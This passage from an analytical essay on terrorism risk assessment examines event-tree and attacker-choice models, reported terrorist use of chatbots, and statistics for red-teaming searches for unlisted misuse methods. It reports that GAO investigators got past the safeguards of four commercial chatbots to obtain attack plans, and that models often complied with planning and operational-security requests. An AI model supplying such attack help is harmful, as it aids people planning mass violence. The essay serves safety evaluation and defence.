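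Five committee members made the case to a wider audience in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagined applying the same method to the September 11 attacks beforehand. Experts would have given a small probability to the choice of the World Trade Center as the target and another to the choice of planes as the weapon. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have produced a very small number, and officials would have dismissed the risk. But the attackers chose the combination that served their aims rather than drawing a target and weapon at random.

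This example is less damaging to event trees than it seems, because any one detailed scenario should have a small probability, and Kaplan and Garrick add up all the scenarios that do similar damage. A more serious fault is that the probabilities stay fixed when the defences change. If airports had made hijacking harder in 2000, an analyst with a fixed tree would have lowered the estimated risk of hijacking without raising the estimate for any other method of attack.

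In its reply to a draft of the report, DHS (2008) said the committee had misunderstood the assessment. According to DHS, the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had considered the terrorists' aims, decisions and likely consequences. One committee member, Stephen Pollock, had argued at a 2007 meeting that this was possible. DHS had also ranked the agents by a simpler form of decision analysis, which confirmed 75% to 80% of the original priorities. DHS accepted only one of the mathematical errors the committee alleged, and said it had no effect on the results.

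DHS had a good answer to the charge that it ignored terrorists' intentions. But an analyst's probabilities reflect the defences in place at the time. If the government then strengthens one defence, the analysts have to reconsider every probability in the tree, including those for methods that the change does not directly affect. DHS could do this every two years, but officials comparing ten possible defences would need ten new sets of judgements.

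DHS's objection to the committee's alternatives was stronger. Those models assume that terrorists know which early choices will lead to the most harm. DHS pointed out that even the US government, with its sophisticated models, could not always predict the consequences of an attack. Analysts would therefore need to know what consequences the terrorists expect, which is harder to find out than what they do.

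DHS also cited a survey of experts and literature by Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who found that specialists disagreed about the use of event trees for terrorism. The two then co-wrote a 2010 paper, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, with DHS's programme manager, Steven Bennett, and others. The paper argued that terrorism risk analysis was too new for any single method to be sufficient, and that probabilistic methods still had a place in it.

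### Models in which the attacker chooses

*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of a National Academies committee's report, proposes three alternatives. The simplest keeps the event tree, but where a branching point represents a terrorist's choice, the analyst assumes that the terrorist takes the branch with the highest expected damage instead of giving every branch a probability. Another is a game-theoretic model in which the consequences vary at random.

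The third has three steps. The government first chooses a set of defences d, which are too large to hide. The attacker sees them and picks the attack a that will do the most damage. The government then limits the damage through a response m, using whatever it has already put in place. The best defences are those that solve

min over d { max over a [ damage(d, a) − max over m mitigated(d, a, m) ] }

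The inner "max over m" is the most that a response can save, the "max over a" is the attacker's choice, and the outer "min over d" is the choice of defences that leaves the attacker's best option as weak as possible. The committee acknowledges that this model is very conservative. The model assumes that attackers want to maximise exactly what the government wants to minimise, and attackers with other aims would do less harm by that measure.

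The committee's chair, Gregory Parnell, developed the approach with two colleagues at the US Military Academy. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009) compared a model of this kind with the standard method, using notional data. Parnell summarised the result in Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* (2009): treating an adversary's decisions as random hazards can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate the total. The three researchers still wanted to use probabilistic analysis to estimate attackers' capabilities, targets' vulnerability and the consequences of attacks.

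The underestimate arises because an event tree averages the harms, weighted by probability, given that an attack takes place. A model whose attacker always picks the worst option returns the largest harm instead. An average can never exceed the largest number in it, so if both models use the same harms, the second result will always be at least as high as the first. The comparison shows that the choice of model can matter a great deal, but because the data are notional, it cannot show how much the choice matters for real threats.

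Analysts can take a middle course between a fixed tree and a perfectly informed attacker. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, use a framework in which the defender models the attacker's decision while uncertain about the attacker's aims and beliefs. The analysis then produces probabilities, as the committee wanted, and allows the attacker to make mistakes, as DHS wanted. Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, applied event trees, decision trees, game theory and combined methods to the same examples to compare their assumptions and results.

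In all these models, even an intelligent attacker can choose only from the attacks that the analysts have entered. This limitation received less attention in the dispute. The committee recommended that DHS prepare a quick way to assess newly recognised and poorly understood threats, but such an assessment can begin only after somebody has recognised the threat.

### A substitution example

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. An attacker has four methods, A to D, and the list omits D. Harm is the expected number of deaths from one attack, allowing for the chance that it fails.

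| Method | Listed? | Harm (invented) | Fixed probability (invented) | Contribution to the event-tree estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| B | yes | 6 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| C | yes | 4 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| D | no | 5 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 1.00 | 7.6 |

A developer adds a safeguard that cuts the harm from A to 2. If the probabilities stay fixed, A now contributes 1 instead of 5, and the estimate falls from 7.6 to 3.6. But an attacker who picks the most harmful option switches to B and causes harm of 6.

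If the developer then cuts all three listed methods to 2, the event-tree estimate falls to 2.3, but the attacker switches to the unlisted method, D, and causes 5. Safeguards against A, B and C cannot lower that figure, even if they reduce all three methods to zero.

The next table adds an attacker between the two extremes, who chooses each method with a probability equal to its share of the methods' total harm. After the developer has cut all three listed methods, for example, D accounts for 5 of the 11 units of harm, so this attacker chooses it with a probability of 45%.

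| Safeguards | Fixed probabilities | Probability proportional to harm | Always the most harmful method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 7.1 | 10 |
| A cut to 2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 6 |
| A, B and C cut to 2 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5 |

The results in the middle column partly address DHS's objection. The attacker in that column often chooses badly, but still does more harm than the event tree predicts with either set of safeguards in place.

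The first column is also more generous than a real assessment, because it includes D. Assessors who had never thought of D would divide its 10% among A, B and C, and after all the cuts they would estimate 2. If they used the committee's approach instead, their imaginary attacker would find nothing worse than 2 among A, B and C, so they would get the same answer. The more sophisticated model does not help them here, because the error is that D is missing from the list.

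The example assumes that an attack will happen whatever methods are available, but some people would give up if their preferred method stopped working. Safeguards against listed methods can therefore reduce the number of attacks as well as the harm from each one.

It also assumes that the attacker knows about D. Assessors could have missed it precisely because it is hard to think of, and attackers may miss it for the same reason. Suppose that an attacker considers D with probability s, and otherwise uses one of the listed methods. After all three cuts, the expected harm is

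5s + 2(1 − s) = 2 + 3s

If one attacker in ten considers D, the result is 2.3, the same as the event-tree estimate. It rises to 3.5 if half do and to 5 if all do. The practical difference between the two kinds of model therefore depends largely on s, or how widely attackers search.

### How widely attackers search

Research on terrorist innovation suggests that s is usually low. In *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (2007), Adam Dolnik compared four groups and described most terrorists as conservative in their choice of weapons and tactics. They copy what has worked for others and improve it in small steps. The Greek group 17 November kept to a narrow range of methods for decades. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with its own programme for unconventional weapons, was at the other extreme. It attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon in 1995.

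Gary Ackerman has studied other exceptions, in which violent groups and traffickers took on demanding engineering projects such as tunnels and submersible vessels. These exceptions matter for catastrophic misuse because one group like Aum could kill more people than many groups that copy each other.

In a 2010 workshop report on innovation in weapons of mass effect, Maria Rasmussen and Mohammed Hafez treat innovation by groups largely as a way of solving problems, and a new security measure can be one of those problems. If so, s is not a fixed trait of attackers, because a developer who blocks every familiar method gives some of them a reason to look for unfamiliar ones.

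Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS gives several reasons for this. Simple weapons are dependable, and a group with little money has to compare any new technology with what already works. Few members of terrorist groups are elite scientists or engineers. Experimenting also makes intelligence agencies more likely to discover the group.

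However, the 80% figure is based on the number of attacks, while a threat list for catastrophic misuse is meant to address deaths. A method used once in ten thousand attacks can cause most of the deaths and hardly change that figure. The September 11 attacks had little effect on the share of attacks by method, but they caused almost all US terrorism deaths in the 2000s.

The argument that AI will lead attackers to consider more methods starts from the reasons they keep to familiar weapons. If those reasons are that expertise is scarce and asking for help is dangerous, an AI model that answers questions in private partly removes both obstacles. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, found that the models could do some military and intelligence tasks that once required scarce human experts. Attackers could also use AI to compare several unfamiliar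 methods before spending money on any of them.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, a conversation with a model cannot replace physical trials, so an attacker who needs them still risks discovery. Second, AI makes familiar methods easier too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a familiar method is worth 6 to a group, and an unfamiliar one is worth 8 minus 3 for the effort of learning it. The group keeps the familiar method, because 6 is more than 5. If AI reduces the effort of learning to 1, the unfamiliar method is worth 7 and the group switches. But if the same AI also raises the value of the familiar method to 7.5, the group has no reason to switch. The effect on s depends on which kind of method AI improves more, and that may differ between groups.

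Models may also steer attackers toward known methods. In OpenAI's pilot exercise with two pandemic experts, GPT-6.2 Astra was weak at proposing novel scenarios without detailed guidance. A user who asks such a model for ideas will probably get methods that someone has already listed, though perhaps not ones the user would otherwise have considered.

### What violent groups have done with AI

Until recently, public evidence suggested that terrorists used AI mainly for propaganda. In June 2025, GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, described the use of AI by terrorist groups in Africa as emerging and unsophisticated (GNET, 2025). Its example was Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), a faction that split from the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram and was using AI to edit videos and written messages.

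A field study published in 2026 gave a very different picture. Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's factions in northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They told her that both main factions used AI to help with weapons, attack planning, their own security and reviews of past missions. In an AFP interview published by eNCA as *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich said the groups had dedicated AI units and trained members to use chatbots.

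In her own summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich dates this use to 2023 and says it includes brainstorming and carrying out new tactics. One former commander told her that trial and error can kill, whereas AI "gives you accuracy". She adds that none of these cases had reached the level of the mass-casualty attacks that AI safety experts warn about.

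Whether these methods are new depends on whether "new" means new to the world, new to a threat list or new only to the group.

| Reported use | What changed | New to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Operating captured weapons | Better execution | Nobody, apart from the individual users |
| Sending smaller, better-coordinated units into battle | Tactics | The group |
| Adapting recreational drones for attacks | A capability the group had lacked | The group |
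| Studying failed attacks and improving security | Better execution, and a group that is harder to stop | Nobody |

The second row comes from a former ISWAP member's account in Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*. Armies have long used small units, and other armed groups had used drones before. The study therefore shows the group carrying out old methods better and more quickly adopting methods that others had developed, but it contains no attack method that was new to the world. Juelich writes that the group's use of AI "remains conventional", in a sentence quoted in The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Some of the former members also said that the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, which she takes as a reason to guard against AI assistance with them.

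The drones are the most relevant example for a threat list. An assessor who knew that drones could be weapons might still have ruled out their use by this group because its members lacked the skills. The list would then have lacked this combination of actor and method.

The study is limited as evidence of uplift. Former members may exaggerate or misremember what AI did for them, and there is no comparable faction without AI, so we can't tell how much the others would have learned from manuals, videos and foreign trainers alone. The reported interview dates also differ. Juelich says summer 2025 and early 2026, whereas Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) gives 2023 to 2024, with some in 2025. Either way, former members can describe only the models that existed while they belonged to the group, so their accounts are of little use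 for judging what the models of late 2026 would add.

Evidence from other countries is thinner. Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* lists the United States, Canada, Israel, Finland, France and Austria among the places where attackers or plotters used AI for planning, surveillance, visualisation or propaganda. Security agencies do not release the details, so it is often hard to tell how they used it. Juelich also mentions that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, used an AI coding tool in place of a human engineer to write software for a rocket, again a familiar weapon.

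The lack of new methods in this record is evidence that s is low, because groups that were very enthusiastic about AI used it mostly to fight more effectively in ways they already knew. It is weaker evidence about the rare group that wants mass casualties and has the patience to prepare for them. A failed attempt at an unfamiliar method might leave no public trace, and a government that discovered one would have good reason to keep it secret.

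The timing is a further reason for caution. If the former members are right, Boko Haram's factions had been using AI in their operations for about two years when GNET described such use in Africa as unsophisticated. Outside analysts would then have underestimated how a well-known group was using widely available chatbots, and they might take at least as long to notice a group exploring an unfamiliar weapon.

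## Red-teaming as a search for unlisted methods

Red-teamers try to find dangerous uses of AI before groups like Boko Haram do. Each test samples one misuse from a very large set of possible misuses, and red-teamers want to learn about the ones they did not test. How much they can learn depends on how they choose their tests.

### Scripted tests and open-ended searches

Most red-teaming starts from a threat that is already on the list. Testers may ask a model a fixed set of questions and count how often it refuses or answers correctly. They may also give it a task and score its progress. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, this way in 2026. On a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most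 capable American models, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism. Testers may also run an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI.

Scripted tests let testers compare models or follow one threat over several years. But someone has to know about a threat before writing questions about it, so these tests usually surprise testers only with a higher or lower score than expected. A scored task can reveal a little more, because a model may reach a known goal by a route the testers had not considered.

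In an open-ended search, experts use a model to pursue a broad aim, following whatever looks promising. They may recognise a dangerous idea that nobody had written a question about. But the results depend heavily on which experts took part, and another team could not easily reproduce them.

Programs can search too. One model writes prompts, another judges the responses, and the program keeps the prompts that work. A program that rewards only success tends to return many versions of the same finding, so some designers also reward variety. They might divide the possible prompts into a grid, with a row for each kind of harm, and have the program look for the best prompt in each cell. This spreads the search out, but the designers choose the rows, and if method D fits none of them, nothing directs the program to look for it. The judging model may also give a response about D a low score because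 the response doesn't resemble any harm the model was told to detect.

| Kind of test | What the testers decide beforehand | What they could discover |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | The threat, the questions and the scoring | An unexpected score |
| Scored task | The goal and the scoring | A new route to a known goal |
| Uplift trial | The task and the comparison group | How much AI helps with a listed method |
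| Automated search that rewards variety | The categories and the judge | New variants within the categories |
| Open-ended search by experts | The experts, their time and their access | An unlisted method, if an expert recognises it |

### When testers find nothing

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and every attempt fails. If each attempt had a probability p of succeeding, the probability of 300 failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At 95% confidence, the testers can rule out any p that would make this less than 5%. The highest value they cannot rule out is the solution of

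(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. For n attempts without a success, the upper bound is roughly 3/n. Kaplan and Garrick reasoned in the same way about their "other" category, using years without an accident instead of attempts.

For a popular model, 1% is a high rate. If 10,000 people made similar attempts, the test results would be compatible with 100 successes. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the testers would need about 3 million failures in a row.

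The bound also rises if the attempts are not independent. If the 300 attempts were 30 ideas in ten wordings each, and the wording made no difference, they would count as only 30 attempts and the bound would be 9.5%. Graders may also overlook some dangerous responses. If they notice only half, the bound for 300 independent attempts is about 2%. They might notice far fewer than half when the method is unforeseen, because they do not know what to look for.

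Even when all the assumptions hold, p describes only the next attempt by the same testers working in the same way. If they have failed 300 times to find a method missing from the threat list, attempt 301 will probably fail too. But such methods may still exist, and people who think differently may find them easily.

### Estimating what a search has missed

Red-teamers usually find something, and they can learn from how often they find the same thing again. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published an estimate, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, of the chance that the next finding will be of a new type:

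chance of a new type ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of findings so far, and f₁ is the number of types that have turned up exactly once. For example, if red-teamers have 200 findings and 12 of them are of types that turned up only once, the Good-Turing estimate is 12/200, or 6%.

This works because any one of the 200 findings, had it come last, would have been new only if none of the other 199 was of the same type. Of the 200 findings, 12 meet that condition.

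This formula estimates what statisticians call the *missing mass*, which *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) explains is the combined probability of all the types not yet seen. The estimate is based on counts of findings and doesn't account for harm, so it differs from the share of risk that a completeness factor leaves over, and the unseen 6% could include the deadliest method.

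With only 200 findings, the estimate is also imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee proved by McAllester and Ortiz. For N independent draws, with a probability of at least 1 − γ,

|missing mass − estimate| ≤ 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N)

For 200 findings and 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), the right-hand side is 0.36. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 42%. The guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution of types, so the actual error will often be much smaller. Still, a developer would need roughly 260,000 findings to guarantee the figure to within one percentage point.

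The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the same estimate to items sampled from language models, using a program to sort the items into types by the words they share. Two items that express one idea in different words can be counted as separate types, which makes the estimate too high. Red-teamers have the same problem. Suppose they have 200 findings (all figures here are invented). If they sort them into broad families, perhaps only 2 findings will be the only one in their family, and the estimate is 1%. If they sort them into detailed variants, perhaps 60 will be the only one of their variant, and the estimate is 30%. Both estimates can be right, because the first is the chance of finding a new family and the second is the chance of finding a new variant. The assessors should use whichever level their safeguards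 depend on.

A related formula, by Good and Toulmin, predicts how many new types will appear if the search continues. Let t be the number of additional findings divided by the number so far, and let f₂, f₃ and so on be the numbers of types seen twice, three times and so on. The expected number of new types is

U(t) = f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − …

*Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* notes that this formula performs well until the search has doubled (t = 1) but can become unstable after that. The instability comes from the powers of t. A type that testers have found 20 times contributes −t²⁰ to the sum, which is −1 when t is 1 but less than −1,000,000 when t is 2. Attackers may try a widely used model thousands of times for each attempt by a red-teamer, so the formula cannot predict what they will find.

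### Software testing as species discovery

Software engineers face a version of this problem where the statistics work much better. A fuzzer is a program that looks for flaws in other software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme compared this to ecologists catching insects in a rainforest. Each input is an insect, and each kind of behaviour it causes in the software is a species. Ecologists have spent decades estimating how many species they have not caught, and Böhme showed how software testers could use the ecologists' formulas.

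In his main example, a fuzzer tested a library for reading images. A species was a path through the library's code, combined with whether the input crashed the program.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen exactly twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 8 in 10 million |
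| Estimated share of all paths already found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The fuzzer had caused no crashes, so the first crash would have been a new species. The chance of a new path is therefore an upper bound on the chance that the next input crashes the program. This bound is more informative than the absence of crashes alone because it also uses data from harmless inputs.

The last row uses another formula from ecology, which estimates the number of undiscovered species as about f₁² / 2f₂. Böhme's numbers give an estimated total of about 6,400 paths from the 12-hour data and 5,200 from the 24-hour data. The fuzzer had found 5,392 after a week, so the first estimate was too high and the second too low. Both errors were under 20%, but no one can expect an estimate of unlisted attack methods to be nearly that accurate.

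Böhme also predicted how much of the library's code the fuzzer would reach if it ran for longer. Eight of his eleven predictions were within one percentage point. The worst, made ten minutes into the run, was that coverage would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% in the next five minutes. It rose to 83.3%. He attributes the jump to the fuzzer's adaptive sampling, in which later inputs depend on how well earlier ones did, so one lucky input can lead the fuzzer to a whole region of the program. In tests on six programs, totalling 8.2 months of running time, the estimates still became more accurate as the number of inputs grew.

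Human red-teamers adapt much more than a fuzzer does. A tester who finds method D will probably spend the rest of the day on it and report 15 more findings. D then no longer counts as a type seen once, so f₁/n falls just after the team has discovered how much it was missing. Instructions can cause the opposite error. If testers are told not to repeat each other's work, nearly every finding is unique and the estimate approaches 100%, however little remains to find.

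Böhme states that his statistical claims apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. The equivalent limit for a red team is what its members can think of. His fuzzer also had a tool that sorted every input automatically, whereas red-teamers have to sort their findings by judgement. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that one input can belong to several species. Similarly, an attack plan may combine several methods.

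### Red-teamers and attackers think of different things

The null bound and the Good-Turing estimate describe what the same searchers would find next, but developers need to know what attackers would find. The invented figures below show how much the two can differ.

| Method | Share of red-teamers' attempts | Share of attackers' attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 25% |
| C | 9.9% | 15% |
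| D | 0.1% | 10% |

There is a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) that D never comes up in 300 independent attempts by the red team. If it doesn't come up, the team would correctly conclude that D accounts for less than 1% of what its own members would try, even though one attacker in ten would use it. The same people would need about 1,000 attempts on average to find D, but a different group might think of it much sooner.

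Such differences are plausible because testers and attackers have different knowledge and aims. Some of the uses of AI that former Boko Haram members described could look harmless in isolation, as Homeland Security Newswire reports, and a tester looking for obviously dangerous responses would probably overlook them. Testing can also exaggerate the danger, since experts will think of methods that hardly any attacker would consider. Developers can compare their testers' ideas with how people actually use a model, but this only covers misuse that has already begun.

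Using two separate red teams also helps to estimate how many types of misuse remain unfound. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one red team finds 20 types of misuse and another finds 15, with 10 in common, the same reasoning gives an estimated total of 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 types between them, so about 5 are missing. But if the teams have similar training, they will find more of the same types. With 14 in common instead of 10, the estimate falls to about 21, and the teams seem to have found everything. The estimate is therefore more believable when the teams have different backgrounds.

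### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Testers also have to allow for the difference in scale between a test and public use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict from a few hundred or thousand queries what would happen over many more. Language models respond partly at random, so a query that usually produces a refusal may occasionally produce something dangerous. They call the chance of this the query's elicitation probability. If queries 1 to n have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one dangerous response is

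1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous response, the probability of at least one is 63%, but a test with 1,000 of those queries would probably find none.

Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and Jones and colleagues found that these grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). If Q(n) is the score that only one query in n reaches, then for large n

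log(1/n) ≈ a × Q(n) + b

This is a straight line. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to the number of queries they expect in public use.

To test the forecasts, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances, then used small samples of these queries to predict the highest elicitation probability in samples of up to 90,000. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of sample size and model, 72% were within that range, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more. Underestimates matter most for safety because they give developers false confidence. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

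Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. A smaller experiment used whole responses, and in three cases out of four the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also used their forecasts to choose which of two models should write a red team's queries. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common answer.

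Jones and colleagues assume that queries in public use resemble those in the test and that users do not adapt to the model's responses, though they acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt. They also had to specify the dangerous behaviour in advance so that a program could recognise it. Their method can therefore show that a listed danger is more common than a clean test suggests, but it cannot reveal method D. A developer could define the behaviour more broadly, as any response that experts think would help someone kill many people. The forecast would then cover unlisted methods that the experts recognised, but people would have to read thousands of responses.

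### A benchmark based on terrorist practice

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist activity online, published a benchmark for terrorist misuse of AI. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) describes the benchmark as the first of its kind. The organisation tested 27 models and graded 2,339 responses across 26 use cases in 13 "threat pillars", according to The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat*. The pillars fall into four domains: direct violence and weapons, psychological influence, support for operations, and autonomous escalation.

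Around a third of the responses gave meaningful uplift, which Tech Against Terrorism defines as help beyond what a web search would easily provide. To measure this, it had an AI agent run equivalent searches and graded the difference. The models refused outright in 57% of cases.

Tech Against Terrorism drew up the benchmark's categories itself, in a taxonomy of 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism, according to Adam Hadley, who directs the benchmark and describes it in CTC Sentinel. The organisation's press release gives the number as 151. The first round tested 26 of the categories, about 17%, and Hadley writes that any gaps he reports are only those visible in this partial sample.

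The sample is also small within each category, averaging about 90 responses per use case, or three per model. If a model refused all three requests, and they were independent, the upper bound on its compliance rate for such requests is 63%. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing use cases across all the models than for ruling out a particular danger in any one model. Hadley calls all the figures lower bounds, because every test consisted of one plain request in English with no follow-up.

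The differences in refusal rates between categories are the most useful result for anyone drawing up a threat list. Models refused about 80% of requests concerning explosives but only about a third of those concerning several other kinds of weapon. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. Hadley concludes that safeguards seem to have been "built around the questions developers expected to be asked". If so, an incomplete threat list leads to incomplete protection, as in the example with methods A to D. Another possible explanation for the compliance on security and planning is that many people have innocent reasons to ask similar questions, and developers may not want to refuse them. This explains the differences between kinds of weapon less well.

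Tech Against Terrorism based its prompts on real terrorist use cases, so none of these tests could have revealed an entirely new method. They could reveal threats that terrorism specialists know about but AI developers have neglected. Hadley says the gap between the two communities is often large. GNET gives the example of Microsoft, whose agreements with AISI and CAISI cover related areas such as criminal misuse but do not appear to include extremism as a distinct threat.

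### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling their developers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, says that all four produced feasible information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack. Every platform's safeguards responded at some point, by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them each time, taking no more than 12 hours on any platform.

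Senator Maggie Hassan asked GAO to describe how malicious users could exploit commercial AI in ways that worsen national security threats and economic harm, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Her request did not specify an attack method. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) reports that GAO then chose two scenarios with its internal experts: a mass-casualty attack with an explosive device and an attack on the electrical grid to cause economic harm. Investigators randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario.

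GAO recorded whether each platform suggested a method. In the mass-casualty scenario, the investigators specified the type of weapon, so the platforms could only suggest how to use it, and both made the same familiar suggestion. The grid scenario specified a target but not a weapon. One platform suggested a drone and the other suggested firearms. This scenario could have produced a new method, but it consisted of only two tests and concerned economic damage, not mass casualties.

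Samples of two are far too small to estimate what was missing, so the Good-Turing formula gives meaningless results here. Both grid suggestions were of types seen only once, so the estimated chance that the next suggestion would be of a new type is 2/2, or 100%. In the explosive scenario, no type was seen exactly once, so the estimate is 0/2, or 0%.

GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons between platforms, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The investigators had also combined the platforms' responses with outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI objected that the report did not always separate ChatGPT's contribution from the rest, as IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports.

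GAO's summary says the information "wasn't new", but that the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The exercise provides little support for the claim about speed, because nobody attempted the same plans with only a search engine. GAO agreed that such a comparison would be useful but said measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope. Some responses contained inaccurate maps, did not account for physical barriers or gave a date when the supposed event was not taking place. The exercise does show that determined people could get past the safeguards of all four products that spring, for attacks that were already widely listed.

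### What developers and government institutes test

Government testing before release also follows categories. Hadley writes that CAISI's agreements with the major developers apply to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CyberScoop reports that AISI and CAISI have had access to developers' models, training data and classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. For OpenAI, the institutes examined cyber, chemical and biological capabilities and "other national security relevant domains". The last phrase could include unlisted methods, but it does not require anyone to look for them. Testers who check whether a classifier blocks a known kind of request may learn a lot about the classifier without learning anything about threats missing from the list.

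The 2026 system cards also mostly report tests within the developers' chosen categories. Anthropic's exercise with expert teams using Claude Mythos 5.2 left room for unexpected answers, but only within one field. OpenAI's pilot exercise with two pandemic experts was the most open-ended of these tests, but it also concerned a listed category.

Two experts are a very small sample of the people who might look for new methods. Each expert's prompts all came from one person's knowledge and habits, however many there were. If each expert counts as a single independent trial, and neither had found anything, up to 78% of similar experts could still have succeeded, at 95% confidence (1 − √0.05). A third expert who also found nothing would lower this bound to 63%, but another thousand unsuccessful prompts from the first two would not change it.

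A developer can describe the extent of such a search without telling attackers which methods it found. It could publish the number of testers, their fields, the hours they worked, whether they worked separately, the number of findings, how many types of finding appeared only once, and how many findings fell outside the existing threat list. Readers could then judge how thorough the search was.

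## Structured methods for generating scenarios

The results of an open-ended search depend on what happens to occur to the participants. Safety engineers have spent decades on procedures that rely less on luck. A structured method divides a problem into parts and requires assessors to ask a set question about every part, including the uninteresting ones. This can stop them from overlooking things they already know, though it can't make up for gaps in their knowledge.

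### Guidewords and backward reasoning

Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A HAZOP team starts with a detailed design and examines one element at a time, such as a pipe. It states what the element should do, then applies a fixed set of guidewords, including "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For a pipe that should carry coolant, "no" means no flow and "reverse" means flow in the wrong direction. The team asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow, and records the answers in a worksheet.

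An AI developer could apply guidewords to its own safeguards, such as a process in which monitoring software alerts a reviewer to suspicious use and the reviewer has a day to respond.

| Guideword | Deviation | Question for the team |
|---|---|---|
| No | No alert arrives | Would anyone notice that the software had stopped working? |
| More | Far more alerts arrive than usual | Which ones would the reviewer leave until later? |
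| Late | The alert arrives after a week | What could the reviewer still do? |
| Other than | The alert goes to the wrong team | Who would pass it on? |

HAZOP looks for deviations from a design, so it needs a design to start from. Safeguards have designs, but there is no comparably detailed plan for the safe use of a general-purpose model. HAZOP is therefore better at finding ways a safeguard could fail than at finding new attack methods.

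In the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), a facilitator combines "what if?" with guidewords about, for example, timing and amount, and the group usually considers a whole process at once. SWIFT produces a list similar to HAZOP's in less time, but the group can miss a detail that a HAZOP team would have had to examine.

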